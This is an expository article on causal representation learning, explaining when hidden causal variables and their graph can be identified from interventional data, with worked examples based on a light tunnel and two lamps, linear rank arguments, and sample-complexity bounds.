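# Identifying hidden causal variables from interventions: proofs, synthetic tests and real experiments

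## Hidden causes, and why observation alone does not identify them

Causal representation learning (CRL) is a branch of machine learning that aims to infer hidden causes, and how they influence one another, from measurements such as the pixels of an image or the gene-expression counts of a cell. In classical causal inference, researchers have already chosen and recorded the variables, such as dose, income or blood pressure. Ordinary representation learning starts from raw data, as CRL does, and trains a neural network to compress each image or cell into a short list of numbers, but none of those numbers has to correspond to a cause.

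*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) gives a simple real example, using pictures taken inside a "light tunnel", a chamber with a light source at one end and, further along, two rotating polarizing filters and a camera. Apart from some noise, five settings determine each picture: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights (R, G and B), and the angles θ1 and θ2 of the two filters. The experimenters control all five, so they can make one depend on another, for instance by making the green light brighter when the red is brighter. A CRL method receives only the pictures and should return five numbers per picture, each tracking one setting, and a graph with an arrow from red to green.

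The physics that turns the five settings into a picture is fairly simple. Pixel values rise roughly linearly with the three brightnesses until the camera overexposes. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ1 − θ2) plus a small constant, so the dimming depends on the difference between the angles, and the separate angles show up only in a halo of reflections around the edge of the picture. The pictures still contain enough information to recover all five settings, as Gamella and colleagues showed by training an ordinary supervised model that did so reliably on new pictures. That model was trained with the true settings as labels, which are not available to a CRL method.

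Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues set out the field's aim in 2021, and Gamella and colleagues cite them for the hopes behind it: causal inference on unstructured data, machine learning that holds up outside its training conditions, and mechanistic models of the world. Much of this depends on predicting what happens when a system changes. A model of associations describes one distribution, while a causal model represents a family of them, one for each intervention on the system, as von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*. Suppose red drives green in all the training pictures. A network can then guess the green brightness from the red, but it will go wrong once somebody sets the green brightness directly. A model with the right variables and the right arrow can predict what happens then, and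 if a second laboratory differs in only one respect, only that part of the model needs relearning. People also want variables they can interpret. According to Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks now recognise that learned features must be uniquely recoverable before anyone can interpret them.

### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

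Write the hidden quantities as Z = (Z1, …, Zn). They are latent causal variables: each one causes what the instrument measures, or causes another such quantity, and nobody records it. A causal graph links them, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. Each variable takes its value from its direct causes and a random term of its own, and the random terms are independent of one another. The conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes is its mechanism. Multiplying the mechanisms gives the joint distribution:

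p(z1, …, zn) = p1(z1 | causes of z1) × … × pn(zn | causes of zn).

The instrument records X = f(Z), where f, the mixing function, is unknown. Theorists usually assume that f is smooth with a smooth inverse, so that different values of the causes never produce the same measurement, and that X has at least as many entries as Z (an image has far more). An encoder is a learned function that maps measurements to estimates of Z, and the ideal encoder is the inverse of f. This equation for X omits measurement noise, which the light tunnel certainly has. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also omit it, following an older literature on separating mixed signals.

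An environment is a dataset collected either without disturbance or under one intervention on the latent variables. Data from several environments are more informative than one large dataset only if we assume that f and every mechanism not intervened on stay the same across environments. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, describe how this would apply to cell biology. Z is the internal state of a cell, such as its protein concentrations, and each environment exposes cells to a different small molecule. Each molecule must then alter a single cellular mechanism. Squires and colleagues do not expect all molecules to be that selective, and suggest filtering for the ones that are.

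A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism and removes its dependence on its causes. For example, the green brightness is drawn at random, independently of the red. Many papers, including the two just cited, call this a "perfect" intervention. A do-intervention is the special case that fixes the value, such as setting green to half power in every picture. A soft intervention changes the mechanism but may leave the dependence in place, so that green still depends on red, but more weakly or with a higher average.

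### What identifiability means

A model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always give different distributions of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is about 69% both when μ = 1 and σ = 2 and when μ = 10 and σ = 20. Even a billion tosses, which would give a very precise estimate of the ratio, could not determine μ and σ separately.

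So identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method, and it is defined for unlimited data and true assumptions. A proof of it does not imply that ten thousand images are enough to recover the latent variables and graph, or that anyone has an algorithm for doing so. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate term, achievability, for the design of an algorithm that provably recovers them. A proof of identifiability also does not cover misspecification, a mismatch between a method's assumptions and the process that produced the data. Measuring the error this causes requires ground truth, meaning the true latent values and the true graph, to compare with the estimate.

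CRL cannot recover Z uniquely, because nobody recorded Z and so the numbering and units of its entries are arbitrary. If Z1 is doubled and f is changed to halve it again, the measurements stay the same. The same is true of any invertible function of a single variable, as long as f undoes it. Theorems therefore prove recovery only up to some class of ambiguity. The first three rows below follow the definitions in Joshi and colleagues, and the examples use the light tunnel.

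| Remaining ambiguity | Relation of the estimate to the truth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | Ẑ = PDZ, with P a reordering and D a diagonal matrix of nonzero scale factors | (2G, −R, 0.5B) |
| Order and one-variable maps | each Ẑi is a smooth invertible function of one Zj | (G³, −R, exp B) |
| Affine map | Ẑ = AZ + b, with A invertible | (R + G, R − G, R + B) |
| Blocks | a group of estimates is an invertible function of a group of true variables | three numbers that jointly fix the colour, two that jointly fix the filter angles |

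The first two rows are element-wise recovery, where each learned number represents one cause. An affine ambiguity loses no information, but every learned number can depend on every cause, so that none of them corresponds to a single dial in the tunnel. Block recovery correctly recovers a group of causes as a whole, but may leave its members mixed together. This is sometimes enough. In *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023), for instance, the variables are themselves vectors, and it is enough to recover each one up to an invertible map. Separating the components of a vector would require further assumptions, such as data from several distributions, or sparsity.

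Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, when neither the mechanisms nor the mixing function has a restricted form, the hidden variables can at best be recovered element-wise from interventional data (the second row), and the graph up to the matching relabelling.

### An arrow between causes, or mixing in the instrument

Two variables are enough to show what goes wrong without interventions. Let e1 and e2 be independent random numbers.

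- Model A has an arrow. Z1 = e1 and Z2 = Z1 + e2, and the instrument reads each variable directly: X1 = Z1, X2 = Z2.
- Model B has none. Z1 = e1 and Z2 = e2, and the instrument mixes them: X1 = Z1, X2 = Z1 + Z2.

In both cases X1 = e1 and X2 = e1 + e2. Suppose there are two lamps and two light sensors. Under Model A, the first lamp affects the second, and each sensor measures only its own lamp. Under Model B, the lamps are independent, but the second sensor also picks up light from the first lamp. Both models produce identical readings, so no statistical test can distinguish them at any sample size, whatever the distributions of e1 and e2.

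A model with the arrow reversed, from Z2 to Z1, can produce the same readings. Let Z2 = e2 and Z1 = Z2 + e1, and let the instrument record X1 = Z1 − Z2 and X2 = Z1. Then X1 = e1 and X2 = e1 + e2.

Squires and colleagues give two models that observation alone cannot distinguish, both with normally distributed noise of variance 1. In the first, Z2 influences Z1 with strength −1, and the measurements are X1 = −2Z1 + 2Z2 and X2 = 2Z1 − Z2. In the second, neither hidden variable influences the other, and the measurements are X1 = −2Z1 + 4Z2 and X2 = 2Z1 − 3Z2. In both models, X1 has variance 20, X2 has variance 13, and their covariance is −16. Because the measurements are normal with mean zero, these values fully determine their distribution.

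Some algebra shows why such pairs always exist. Collect the strengths of the arrows in a matrix B, so that Z = BZ + e. Solving for Z gives Z = (I − B)⁻¹e, and if the instrument applies a matrix G, then

X = GZ = G(I − B)⁻¹e.

The data depend on G and B only through the product G(I − B)⁻¹, so one can remove an arrow from B and change the mixing G to compensate. The same is true in the nonlinear case. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that one can always take the independent random terms as the latent variables, draw a graph with no arrows, and put the whole causal structure into the mixing function. They call this the "spurious ICA solution", after independent component analysis (ICA), the standard technique for separating independent sources from a mixture.

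The problem is this severe because the instrument, G, is unknown. If researchers measure the causal variables themselves, G is the identity, and Hyvärinen and colleagues show that the arrows of a linear model without cycles can then be identified from observation, provided the random terms are independent and not Gaussian. If the terms are Gaussian, the arrows cannot be identified even when G is the identity, because "X1 causes X2" and "X2 causes X1" fit equally well. An experiment can distinguish Model A from Model B, because a hard intervention on Z2 removes the correlation between X1 and X2 only under Model A.

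### Why independence does not undo a nonlinear mixture

If we want only the independent terms e1 and e2, and not the arrows, we can usually recover them when the mixing is linear. A sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than its parts, so the combinations of measurements that look least Gaussian are the sources, up to order and scale. This fails when the sources are Gaussian, because rotating a cloud of standard normal points leaves its distribution unchanged.

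Nonlinear mixing removes the guarantee. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that infinitely many solutions exist whenever the space of mixing functions is unrestricted. Later papers usually cite the 1999 journal version. The core of the argument is a short construction that Darmois published in 1952.

Take two measurements and declare the first, X1, to be a source. For the second source, compute

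z = P(X2 < x2 | X1 = x1),

which is the rank of x2, on a scale from 0 to 1, among all cases that share the same x1. Within any such group the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. They do so whatever x1 is, and therefore z is independent of X1. Together X1 and z also determine X2. The pair passes every test for being the independent sources, although X1 may be a thorough mixture of the real ones. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) remarks, this leads to the absurd position that any observed variable at all could count as an independent component. And there is no need to begin with X1: any smooth function of the two measurements that leaves something over for the second source will do.

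We can test the procedure on Models A and B, with e1 and e2 standard normal. If we start from X1 = e1, the rank of X2 is a function of e2 alone, which is correct. If we start from X2 = e1 + e2, the rank of X1 is a function of e1 − e2, and e1 + e2 and e1 − e2 are also independent. The procedure has therefore produced two incompatible pairs of sources, and the data give no reason to prefer either. This example is another case of the Gaussian rotation, but the construction also works for other distributions, where a linear method would have had a unique answer.

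Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gave the result a form aimed at neural networks that try to "disentangle" the factors behind images. They start with the true sources, assumed independent, and build a rival set:

1. Replace each source by its rank between 0 and 1, which gives independent uniform variables.
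2. Stretch each of these into a standard normal variable.
3. Apply a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries. The result is again a set of independent standard normals, but each one now depends on all the sources.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

The rival sources have exactly the same distribution as the true ones. For example, two uniform sources can be converted to standard normal values, reflected using the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), and converted back to uniform values. This map leaves true values of (0.50, 0.50) unchanged but turns (0.84, 0.50) into (0.72, 0.21), so changing only the first true source changes both rivals. Composing the original mixing function with the inverse of this map gives a second model with the same distribution of images, so a method that uses only images has no basis for choosing between the two models. There are infinitely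 many such rivals because infinitely many reflections are suitable.

The theorem covers only independent sources, though Locatello and colleagues expected something similar to hold for dependent ones. The independent case is already a problem for CRL, because a method has to allow for a graph without arrows, and Varıcı and colleagues note that recovery fails even there. Adding arrows also makes it possible to confuse Model A with Model B.

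The theorem rules out success for arbitrary models, but Locatello and colleagues noted that real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit. Their 2018 experiments gave little sign that the assumptions then in use did so. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, and random seeds and tuning choices seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels. Work since then has mostly looked for extra information to add.

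### Where the missing information can come from

In the lecture slides *Causal Representation Learning*, Magliacane (2026) groups the options into four kinds: restricting the causal model or the mixing function, collecting several views of the same state, using interventions, and using time.

The oldest remedy is to restrict the nonlinearity, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen themselves proposed an identifiable version of their problem with a strong restriction of this kind. Time helps because the impossibility argument treats each data point as a separate draw. In *Publications*, Hyvärinen includes this condition when he describes the 1999 result, saying that the solution is highly non-unique if the data has no temporal structure. In a time series, independent sources must be independent at every delay, so that today's value of one carries no information about yesterday's value of another. This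 adds many constraints that the rank construction need not satisfy.

With several views of the same scene, such as a photograph and a set of sensor readings, what the views share can be separated from what is specific to each. Often this identifies the shared variables only as a block, without separating them from one another. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *causal representation learning* page lists a proof that self-supervised learning isolates the content common to all views. Sparsity assumptions can also help with identification, for example the assumption that each mechanism involves only a few of the other variables.

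According to Gamella and colleagues, the most prevalent class of methods relies on interventions, or on before-and-after pairs that show the same case with and without an intervention. An intervention on a single variable replaces one factor in the product of mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged, though it may change every pixel in the measurements. With a wrong set of latent variables, several mechanisms would generally have to change at once to account for the same shift. The theorems have to establish how many interventions, and of what kind, are needed to rule out every wrong set.

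## What interventions identify when measurements are linear, and how much data it takes

The counting is simplest when everything is linear, meaning the mechanisms are weighted sums and the measurements are X = GZ for an unknown matrix G. Squires and colleagues solved this case using only the variances and covariances of the measurements. When the random terms are Gaussian with mean zero, the data contain no other information, so their proof covers the hardest case.

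### One square for each mechanism

Take the two lamps and two light sensors again, with an arrow from the first lamp to the second under Model A (Z2 = Z1 + e2) and stray light in the second sensor under Model B. Let e1 and e2 be independent normal variables with variance 1. In both models e1 = X1 and e2 = X2 − X1, so the log-density of a pair of readings is a constant minus half of

X1² + (X2 − X1)² = 2X1² − 2X1X2 + X2².

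Each mechanism contributes its random term, divided by that term's standard deviation and then squared. The coefficients on the right, written as a symmetric matrix, are [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], which is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the readings.

An intervention on one latent variable replaces that variable's square and leaves the others unchanged. The table gives the resulting change in the inverse covariance matrix for three experiments.

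| Experiment | Change under Model A | Change under Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Set the variance of Z1 to 4 | [[−3/4, 0], [0, 0]] | the same |
| Set the variance of e2 to 4 and keep any arrow into Z2 | [[−3/4, 3/4], [3/4, −3/4]] | the same |
| Draw Z2 independently of Z1, with variance 4 | [[−1, 1], [1, −3/4]] | [[−3/4, 3/4], [3/4, −3/4]] |

Changing the variance of Z1, or only the random part of Z2, does not distinguish the two models. The hard intervention on Z2 does, because it makes the two readings uncorrelated under Model A, and no change to one lamp can do this under Model B. The covariance of Model B's readings equals the variance of Z1, which is above zero whenever both lamps have nonzero variance. The model with the arrow reversed cannot produce uncorrelated readings either, because their covariance after a hard intervention is either the new variance of Z1 or the variance of e1, both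 of which are also above zero.

The models also differ in the rank of the change, the number of linearly independent rows in its matrix. The matrices [[−3/4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[−3/4, 3/4], [3/4, −3/4]] have rank one because one row is a multiple of the other. The matrix [[−1, 1], [1, −3/4]] has rank two. The same pattern holds for any number of variables, because an intervention subtracts one square and adds another, and each square corresponds to a matrix of rank one. If the target has no causes, both squares are multiples of the target's own square, so the change has rank one. If it has causes, a hard intervention subtracts a square that involves them and adds one that does not, so the change has rank two.

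The unknown instrument does not affect these ranks. Let Θ be the inverse covariance matrix of the latent variables and H the matrix that undoes G. The inverse covariance matrix of the measurements is HᵀΘH. Because H is the same in every environment, it leaves the rank of a difference unchanged. If there are more measurements than latent variables, H is a pseudoinverse, and the rank of the measurements' covariance matrix equals the number of latent variables, so that number does not have to be known in advance. With measurement noise, the covariance matrix generally has full rank, so its rank would no longer give the number of latent variables.

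### From ranks to variables and arrows

Squires and colleagues turned the rank rule into an algorithm. It needs one dataset collected without interventions and one from a hard intervention on each latent variable, but the user does not have to know which variable each intervention targeted.

1. Compare each environment with the undisturbed one, and pick a difference of rank one. Its target has no causes, and the difference gives the combination of measurements that tracks the target.
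2. Project the directions found so far out of the remaining differences. When a difference drops to rank one, the directions already found include all the direct causes of its target.
3. Check which of the earlier directions the projection really needed. Those belong to ancestors of the target, meaning its direct or indirect causes.
4. With the order settled, split each inverse covariance matrix into squares, one per variable. After a hard intervention the target's new square contains the target alone, which separates it from its causes. Its square in the undisturbed data then gives the arrows into it and their strengths.

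In the lamp example, the experiment on Z1 changes only the coefficient of X1² in the quadratic form, so Z1 is a multiple of X1. After the hard intervention on Z2, the inverse covariance matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 1/4]]. X1 has variance 1 there, so its term is X1², and subtracting it leaves X2²/4. Z2 is therefore a multiple of X2. In the undisturbed data the same subtraction leaves (X2 − X1)², so Z2 equals Z1 plus a random term of variance 1, and the two experiments together have identified the variables, the arrow and the instrument.

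### One intervention for every variable

With d latent variables, d hard interventions and a dataset collected without intervention are enough to recover the graph and the latent variables, up to the variables' order and scale. This holds for any graph. Squires and colleagues also proved that if each intervention targets a single variable, d interventions are necessary in the worst case.

The proof of necessity uses the same construction that shows observation alone is insufficient. Suppose Z1 has causes and no experiment intervenes on it. We can then replace Z1 with its own random term, delete every arrow into it, and let G add the contribution of the causes back in. The new model gives the same distribution as the original in every environment. This is why setting the variance of Z1 in the lamp experiment fails. No experiment there intervenes on Z2, and Model B is Model A with e2 in place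 of Z2.

Leaving out the variable without causes does a different kind of damage. Suppose we have the undisturbed data and the hard intervention on Z2, but no experiment on Z1. The change has rank two, which establishes that there is an arrow and that the intervention hit its receiving end. Squires and colleagues discuss a two-variable case like this one, and mention preliminary computations which suggest that the numerical parameters remain ambiguous. They do in the lamp example. The rival pair Z1′ = X1 + X2 and Z2′ = 4X1 − X2 fits exactly as well as the true pair:

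- In the undisturbed data, Z1′ has variance 5, and Z2′ is Z1′ plus an independent term of variance 5.
- After the intervention, Z1′ still has variance 5, and Z2′ is independent of it with variance 20.

These variances match those of Model A under the same intervention, apart from the units, so the rival is Model A measured with a different instrument. The missing experiment on Z1 would rule out the rival, because it would identify X1 as the variable without causes.

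Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines showed in 2005 that if researchers could record the causal variables directly, d − 1 interventions on single variables would be enough even in the worst case. So in the linear case, observing the variables only through an unknown instrument raises the worst-case requirement by just one experiment. Covering every latent variable is harder, because researchers who don't know what the latent variables are may have trouble making sure they have intervened on each one.

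### What soft interventions leave ambiguous

Step 4 of the algorithm requires hard interventions. In the cell-biology application that Squires and colleagues have in mind, each small molecule would have to disrupt its target mechanism completely, but many real perturbations presumably only weaken a dependence.

Suppose an experiment on the lamps halves the influence of Z1 on Z2, so that Z2 = ½Z1 + e2. Define a rival variable Z2′ = Z2 + cZ1 for any number c. In the undisturbed data Z2′ = (1 + c)Z1 + e2, and under the intervention Z2′ = (½ + c)Z1 + e2. For almost every c this is a valid causal model, with an arrow from Z1 to Z2′ and a soft intervention that changes the strength of that arrow. The instrument's readings can be written as a linear function of Z1 and either Z2 or Z2′, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. A hard intervention would determine c, because Z2′ would then be a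 fresh random term plus cZ1, which is independent of Z1 only when c is zero.

This is recovery up to ancestors, meaning that each estimate may contain an unknown amount of the variable's direct and indirect causes. Soft interventions also identify the graph only partly. Squires and colleagues give a three-variable example in which they cannot distinguish the chain Z3 → Z2 → Z1 from the same chain with an extra arrow from Z3 to Z1. One soft intervention per variable does identify which variables are ancestors of which, and therefore which variables an intervention could affect, but not through which paths.

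If the target has causes, even this weaker result holds only if the intervention changes the strength of at least one arrow into the target. Changing only the random term, as in the second experiment in the table, produces a rank-one change even though the target has a cause. Squires and colleagues assume that such interventions do not occur, and show with a pair of two-variable models that the theorem is false without this assumption.

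The graph is lost partly because the latent variables depend linearly on one another. In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2023) kept the measurements linear but let the mechanisms be sufficiently nonlinear, for instance small neural networks. They proved that soft interventions then identify the full graph, though the recovered latent variables are still partly mixed.

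### Several unknown targets at once

The assumption that each intervention targets a single variable is also strong. Genetic perturbations have off-target effects, and a robot's action is likely to move several things. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) allows each environment to intervene on any set of latent variables, and the learner doesn't know which variables are in the set or how many. The paper assumes linear measurements but allows nonlinear causal mechanisms.

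Their method works with the score, the gradient of the log-density. For Gaussian data the score at a point X is −ΘX, where Θ now denotes the inverse covariance matrix of the measurements, so comparing scores between environments means comparing the same matrices as before. Intervening on both Z1 and Z2 replaces two squares, and the total change is the sum of the changes from intervening on each variable separately. Suppose three environments have interventions on {Z1, Z2}, {Z2, Z3} and {Z1, Z3}. Adding the changes from {Z1, Z2} and {Z1, Z3}, subtracting the change from {Z2, Z3} and halving the result gives the change that an intervention on Z1 alone would have caused. Much the same search for variables without causes can then begin.

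This arithmetic works only if the environments include as many linearly independent target sets as there are latent variables. If two variables are always targeted together, for example, no combination of environments can separate them. A variable targeted in several environments must also receive the same new mechanism each time. Under these conditions, and some regularity conditions on the distributions, Varıcı and colleagues proved that, as with single targets, hard interventions identify the latent variables up to order and scale if the random terms are additive, and soft interventions identify them up to ancestors. To recover the graph from hard interventions, they also assume that every arrow produces a detectable dependence between the two variables it joins. The number of datasets is still the number of latent variables plus one.

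Not knowing the intervention targets greatly increases the computation required. The algorithm has to try whole-number combinations of environments until one behaves like an intervention on a suitable single target. In the worst case, the number of combinations grows faster than exponentially, reaching about 3 × 10¹⁴ with eight latent variables.

Varıcı and colleagues ran simulations with linear Gaussian mechanisms, four to eight latent variables and 100,000 samples from each environment. They scored the graph by structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edge changes that turn the estimated graph into the true one. With hard interventions and ten measurements, the average SHD was 0.75 for four latent variables, where the true graph had about three arrows. For eight latent variables, the true graph had about 14 arrows and the average SHD was 9.7, not much better than the score of about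 14 that a graph with no arrows would have received. The latent variables were recovered more accurately. Their mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between true and learned variables after the best one-to-one matching, fell only from 0.98 with four variables to 0.87 with eight. All the assumptions held in these simulations, so the errors must come from the finite sample and how the algorithm handles it.

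### Judging ranks from a finite sample

Sampling error is a particular problem for arguments about rank, because a matrix estimated from data almost never has rank exactly one. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold. Squires and colleagues square the singular values of the difference matrix, which measure its size in each independent direction, and treat the rank as one if the largest square is at least 99% of the total.

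In the lamp example, the change for the hard intervention on Z2 is [[−1, 1], [1, −3/4]], which has rank two, but the largest squared singular value makes up 99.5% of the total. Even with unlimited data, the 99% rule would treat this matrix as having rank one and remove Z1 from the ancestors of Z2. A threshold of 99.9% would keep the arrow, but Squires and colleagues note that stricter thresholds also produce denser graphs, which in a real sample means more false arrows. The right threshold depends on how strong the effects are, which the user does not know in advance.

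In their synthetic test, Squires and colleagues generated 500 random models per sample size, each with five latent variables, ten measurements and hard interventions. As the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000, the errors in the estimated instrument and arrow strengths shrank, and the method identified all the targets correctly in a growing share of the models. To test more realistic parameters, they fitted their model to gene-expression measurements from a lung cancer cell line and generated new data from the fitted model. Because the effects in this model were weaker, they used samples of between one million and 100 million, and the method recovered the model in that range. The original experiment had measured 90,000 cells, less than a tenth of the smallest sample.

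The assumption that every intervention has a single target can be checked against the measurements, because it implies that no difference matrix has a rank above two. Squires and colleagues tested a simple version of this check on simulated data with 2,500 samples, and it separated single-target from two-target interventions at a rate well above chance. Passing the check does not prove the assumption, because interventions on two latent variables at a time also give differences of rank two if the latent variables do not influence one another.

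### A bound on the number of samples

Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues (2024) gave the first finite-sample guarantees in *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning*. They assume linear measurements, mechanisms of almost any smooth form, and one soft intervention on each latent variable, with N samples from every environment. Because the interventions are soft, they aim to recover the graph up to ancestors. They prove a slightly stronger result for the variables, showing that each estimate mixes a variable only with its direct causes.

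They write δ for the probability of failure and ε for the size of the remaining error in the latent variables, beyond the mixing that soft interventions make unavoidable. A sample of order

((1/ε) × log(1/δ))⁴

is enough for the variables. Turned around, this means that the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N to the power −1/4. Halving it takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much data, and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much. A laboratory with 10,000 cells per environment would need 160,000 to halve the bound and 2.56 million to quarter it. For comparison, the error of an ordinary average shrinks as N to the power −1/2, so that halving it takes four times the data.

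Increasing confidence takes much less additional data than increasing accuracy. The full version of the bound contains log(8n/δ), where n is the number of latent variables and δ is the probability of failure. With five latent variables, lowering δ from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the required sample size by about 3.3.

The fourth power comes from how the method estimates the score. Acartürk and colleagues first prove a general theorem that converts the accuracy of any consistent score estimate into the accuracy of the graph and the variables. They then apply it to a kernel-based estimator, which makes few assumptions about the shape of the distribution, because it was the only one they knew of with a finite-sample guarantee. Its error shrinks as N to the power −1/4, and the final result has the same rate. If we know that the data are Gaussian, we can compute the score from the inverse covariance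 matrix, whose error shrinks as N to the power −1/2, and by the general theorem four times the data should then halve the error. The factor of 16 therefore comes mostly from not assuming a distribution. It is also an upper bound on the data needed, and a better method might need less.

The number of latent variables may be a bigger obstacle. The bound for the graph contains this number to the fourth power, so doubling it requires at least 16 times the data. The bound also depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue among all the matrices whose rank the algorithm might have to judge, which measures how clearly the algorithm can tell a direction that is present from one that is absent. With n latent variables there are about 2ⁿ such matrices. Acartürk and colleagues computed this eigenvalue for simulated models with three, five and ten latent variables and found that it falls exponentially as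 latent variables are added, while the number of measurements makes no difference. Since the bound contains the inverse of the eigenvalue to the fourth power, the guaranteed sample size grows exponentially with the number of latent variables.

The same simulations used about 316 to 100,000 samples per environment, with 100 random models for each setting. The probability of recovering the graph dropped steadily as the error in the estimated scores grew. Acartürk and colleagues attribute this to their algorithm's sensitivity to mistakes about rank. But the simulated data were linear and Gaussian, and the researchers estimated the scores from the inverse covariance matrix, so the experiments do not test the kernel estimator or the −1/4 rate.

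### Fewer environments, at a price

Identifying a thousand latent variables would require a thousand single-target interventions. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduces the number for d latent variables to about log d by intervening on many variables at once, again without knowing which. The paper assumes that the mechanisms and measurements are linear and that the noise has fairly light tails, but does not otherwise restrict the noise's shape.

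Their main condition is separation. For every pair of latent variables, some environment must hit one and spare the other, and another environment must do the reverse. With four variables, four environments are enough:

- Environment 1 hits Z1 and Z2.
- Environment 2 hits Z3 and Z4.
- Environment 3 hits Z1 and Z3.
- Environment 4 hits Z2 and Z4.

For larger systems, we can number the variables in binary and use two environments for each digit. In one, we intervene on every variable whose number has a 0 in that position, and in the other, on every variable whose number has a 1 there. This takes 20 environments for 1,024 variables.

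The reduction depends on the kind of intervention. Lee and colleagues use do-interventions, which remove the effects of both the target's causes and its random term, so the target stops varying. In Environment 2 only Z1 and Z2 still vary, so all the measurements lie in the plane spanned by the first two columns of G. In Environment 4 only Z1 and Z3 vary, so the measurements lie in the plane spanned by the first and third columns. The two planes meet in a line, which gives the first column of G up to scale. The other columns can be found in the same way. To find which variables were targeted in each environment, the method takes every combination of environments and computes the dimension of the overlap between their measurement spaces. That dimension is the number of variables that vary in all of those environments, and together these counts determine the target sets.

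If the interventions instead gave each target a new random value, every variable would keep varying and the planes would not form. Varıcı and colleagues proved that this kind of separation is not sufficient for hard interventions that leave the targets random. Their requirement of n + 1 environments therefore does not conflict with the logarithmic count of Lee and colleagues, which assumes interventions that hold their targets constant.

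Once G is known, inverting it gives the latent variables but not the arrows between them. To find the arrows, Lee and colleagues record the otherwise undisturbed system at two noise settings, and require the ratio of the two noise variances to differ between latent variables. They then solve a generalized eigenvalue problem to find combinations of the latent variables that, in effect, contain a single random term. For the lamps, Z2 − Z1 is one such combination because it equals e2, and its coefficients give the arrow and its strength. If the variances of e1 and e2 changed by the same factor, the variance of every mixture of them would too, and the method could not pick out the right combinations.

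This condition is demanding because the ratios must all be different, so at most one can equal 1 and the noise of every other latent variable has to change between the two settings. The logarithmic count does not include this system-wide change. Lee and colleagues suggest, as a natural application, experiments that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to perturb several genes in the same cell. With the binary design, each environment would have to freeze half of the latent variables completely, and any random variation left in them would make the planes only approximate.

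The error bounds are better than the fourth-root rate. Lee and colleagues also assume that the columns of G are not too close to parallel, since nearly parallel columns make the overlaps hard to measure. The average error in a column of G is then at most of order

√(r log(pn) / n),

where n is now the total number of samples, p the number of measurements, and r the largest number of latent variables left free in any environment. Apart from the logarithm, halving this error takes four times the data. For the graph, the method finds every arrow correctly with high probability if the weakest one is stronger than a constant times √(d² log(pn) / n). Doubling the number of latent variables therefore takes about four times the data if the weakest arrow is to remain detectable. With ten latent variables, 100 measurements and 100,000 samples, the expression comes to about 0.13, to be multiplied by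 the constant.

Lee and colleagues compare this rate with the N to the power −1/4 of Acartürk and colleagues, but the improvement applies to a narrower model. Lee and colleagues assume linear mechanisms and frozen targets, which lets them work from covariances, while Acartürk and colleagues allow nonlinear mechanisms and soft interventions, and have to estimate the gradient of an unknown density. Lee and colleagues report no simulations, and their bounds leave the constants unspecified, so the bounds can't be used to calculate the sample size a particular system needs.

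## What interventions identify when measurements are nonlinear

The arguments for linear measurements depend on the ranks of covariance matrices, but with a nonlinear instrument those ranks need not reflect the number of latent variables. For example, if a lamp of brightness Z1 produces three readings equal to Z1, Z1² and Z1³, their covariance matrix generally has rank three, although there is only one latent variable. A proof for nonlinear mixing has to use something that can still be detected after an unknown smooth distortion. Two candidates are the set of values that the latent variables can take and the ratio between the probability densities of two environments.

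### Holding one variable still

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses the set of values the latent variables can take. It assumes that the mixing function is a polynomial of known degree, but almost nothing about the latent distribution or the causal graph, which may even contain cycles.

Their first step, which uses no interventions, is to train an encoder together with a decoder, a learned function that maps the estimates back to the measurements. The decoder must be a polynomial of the right degree and must reproduce every measurement. Suppose there is one latent variable z, three measurements and a polynomial of degree two. The true and learned decoders must produce the same measurements, so both the estimate ẑ and its square ẑ² are polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ had degree two, ẑ² would have degree four, so ẑ can only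 be az + b. With more latent variables, the same argument shows that the estimates are an affine function of the true values. There must be at least as many measurements as a polynomial of that degree has terms, which is 21 for five latent variables and degree two and 3,003 for ten latent variables and degree five, though sparse polynomials need fewer.

The second step uses a do-intervention. Suppose an experimenter holds the green light at half power while the other settings vary. The learner has no label for the fixed variable, but it requires one of its estimates to be constant across all the pictures from that environment. By the first step, this estimate is a weighted sum of the true settings plus a constant. Green is constant in these pictures, so the weighted sum of the other settings must be constant too. Those settings vary freely, so their weights must all be zero, and the estimate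 is green up to scale and a shift. One do-intervention on each variable therefore gives element-wise recovery.

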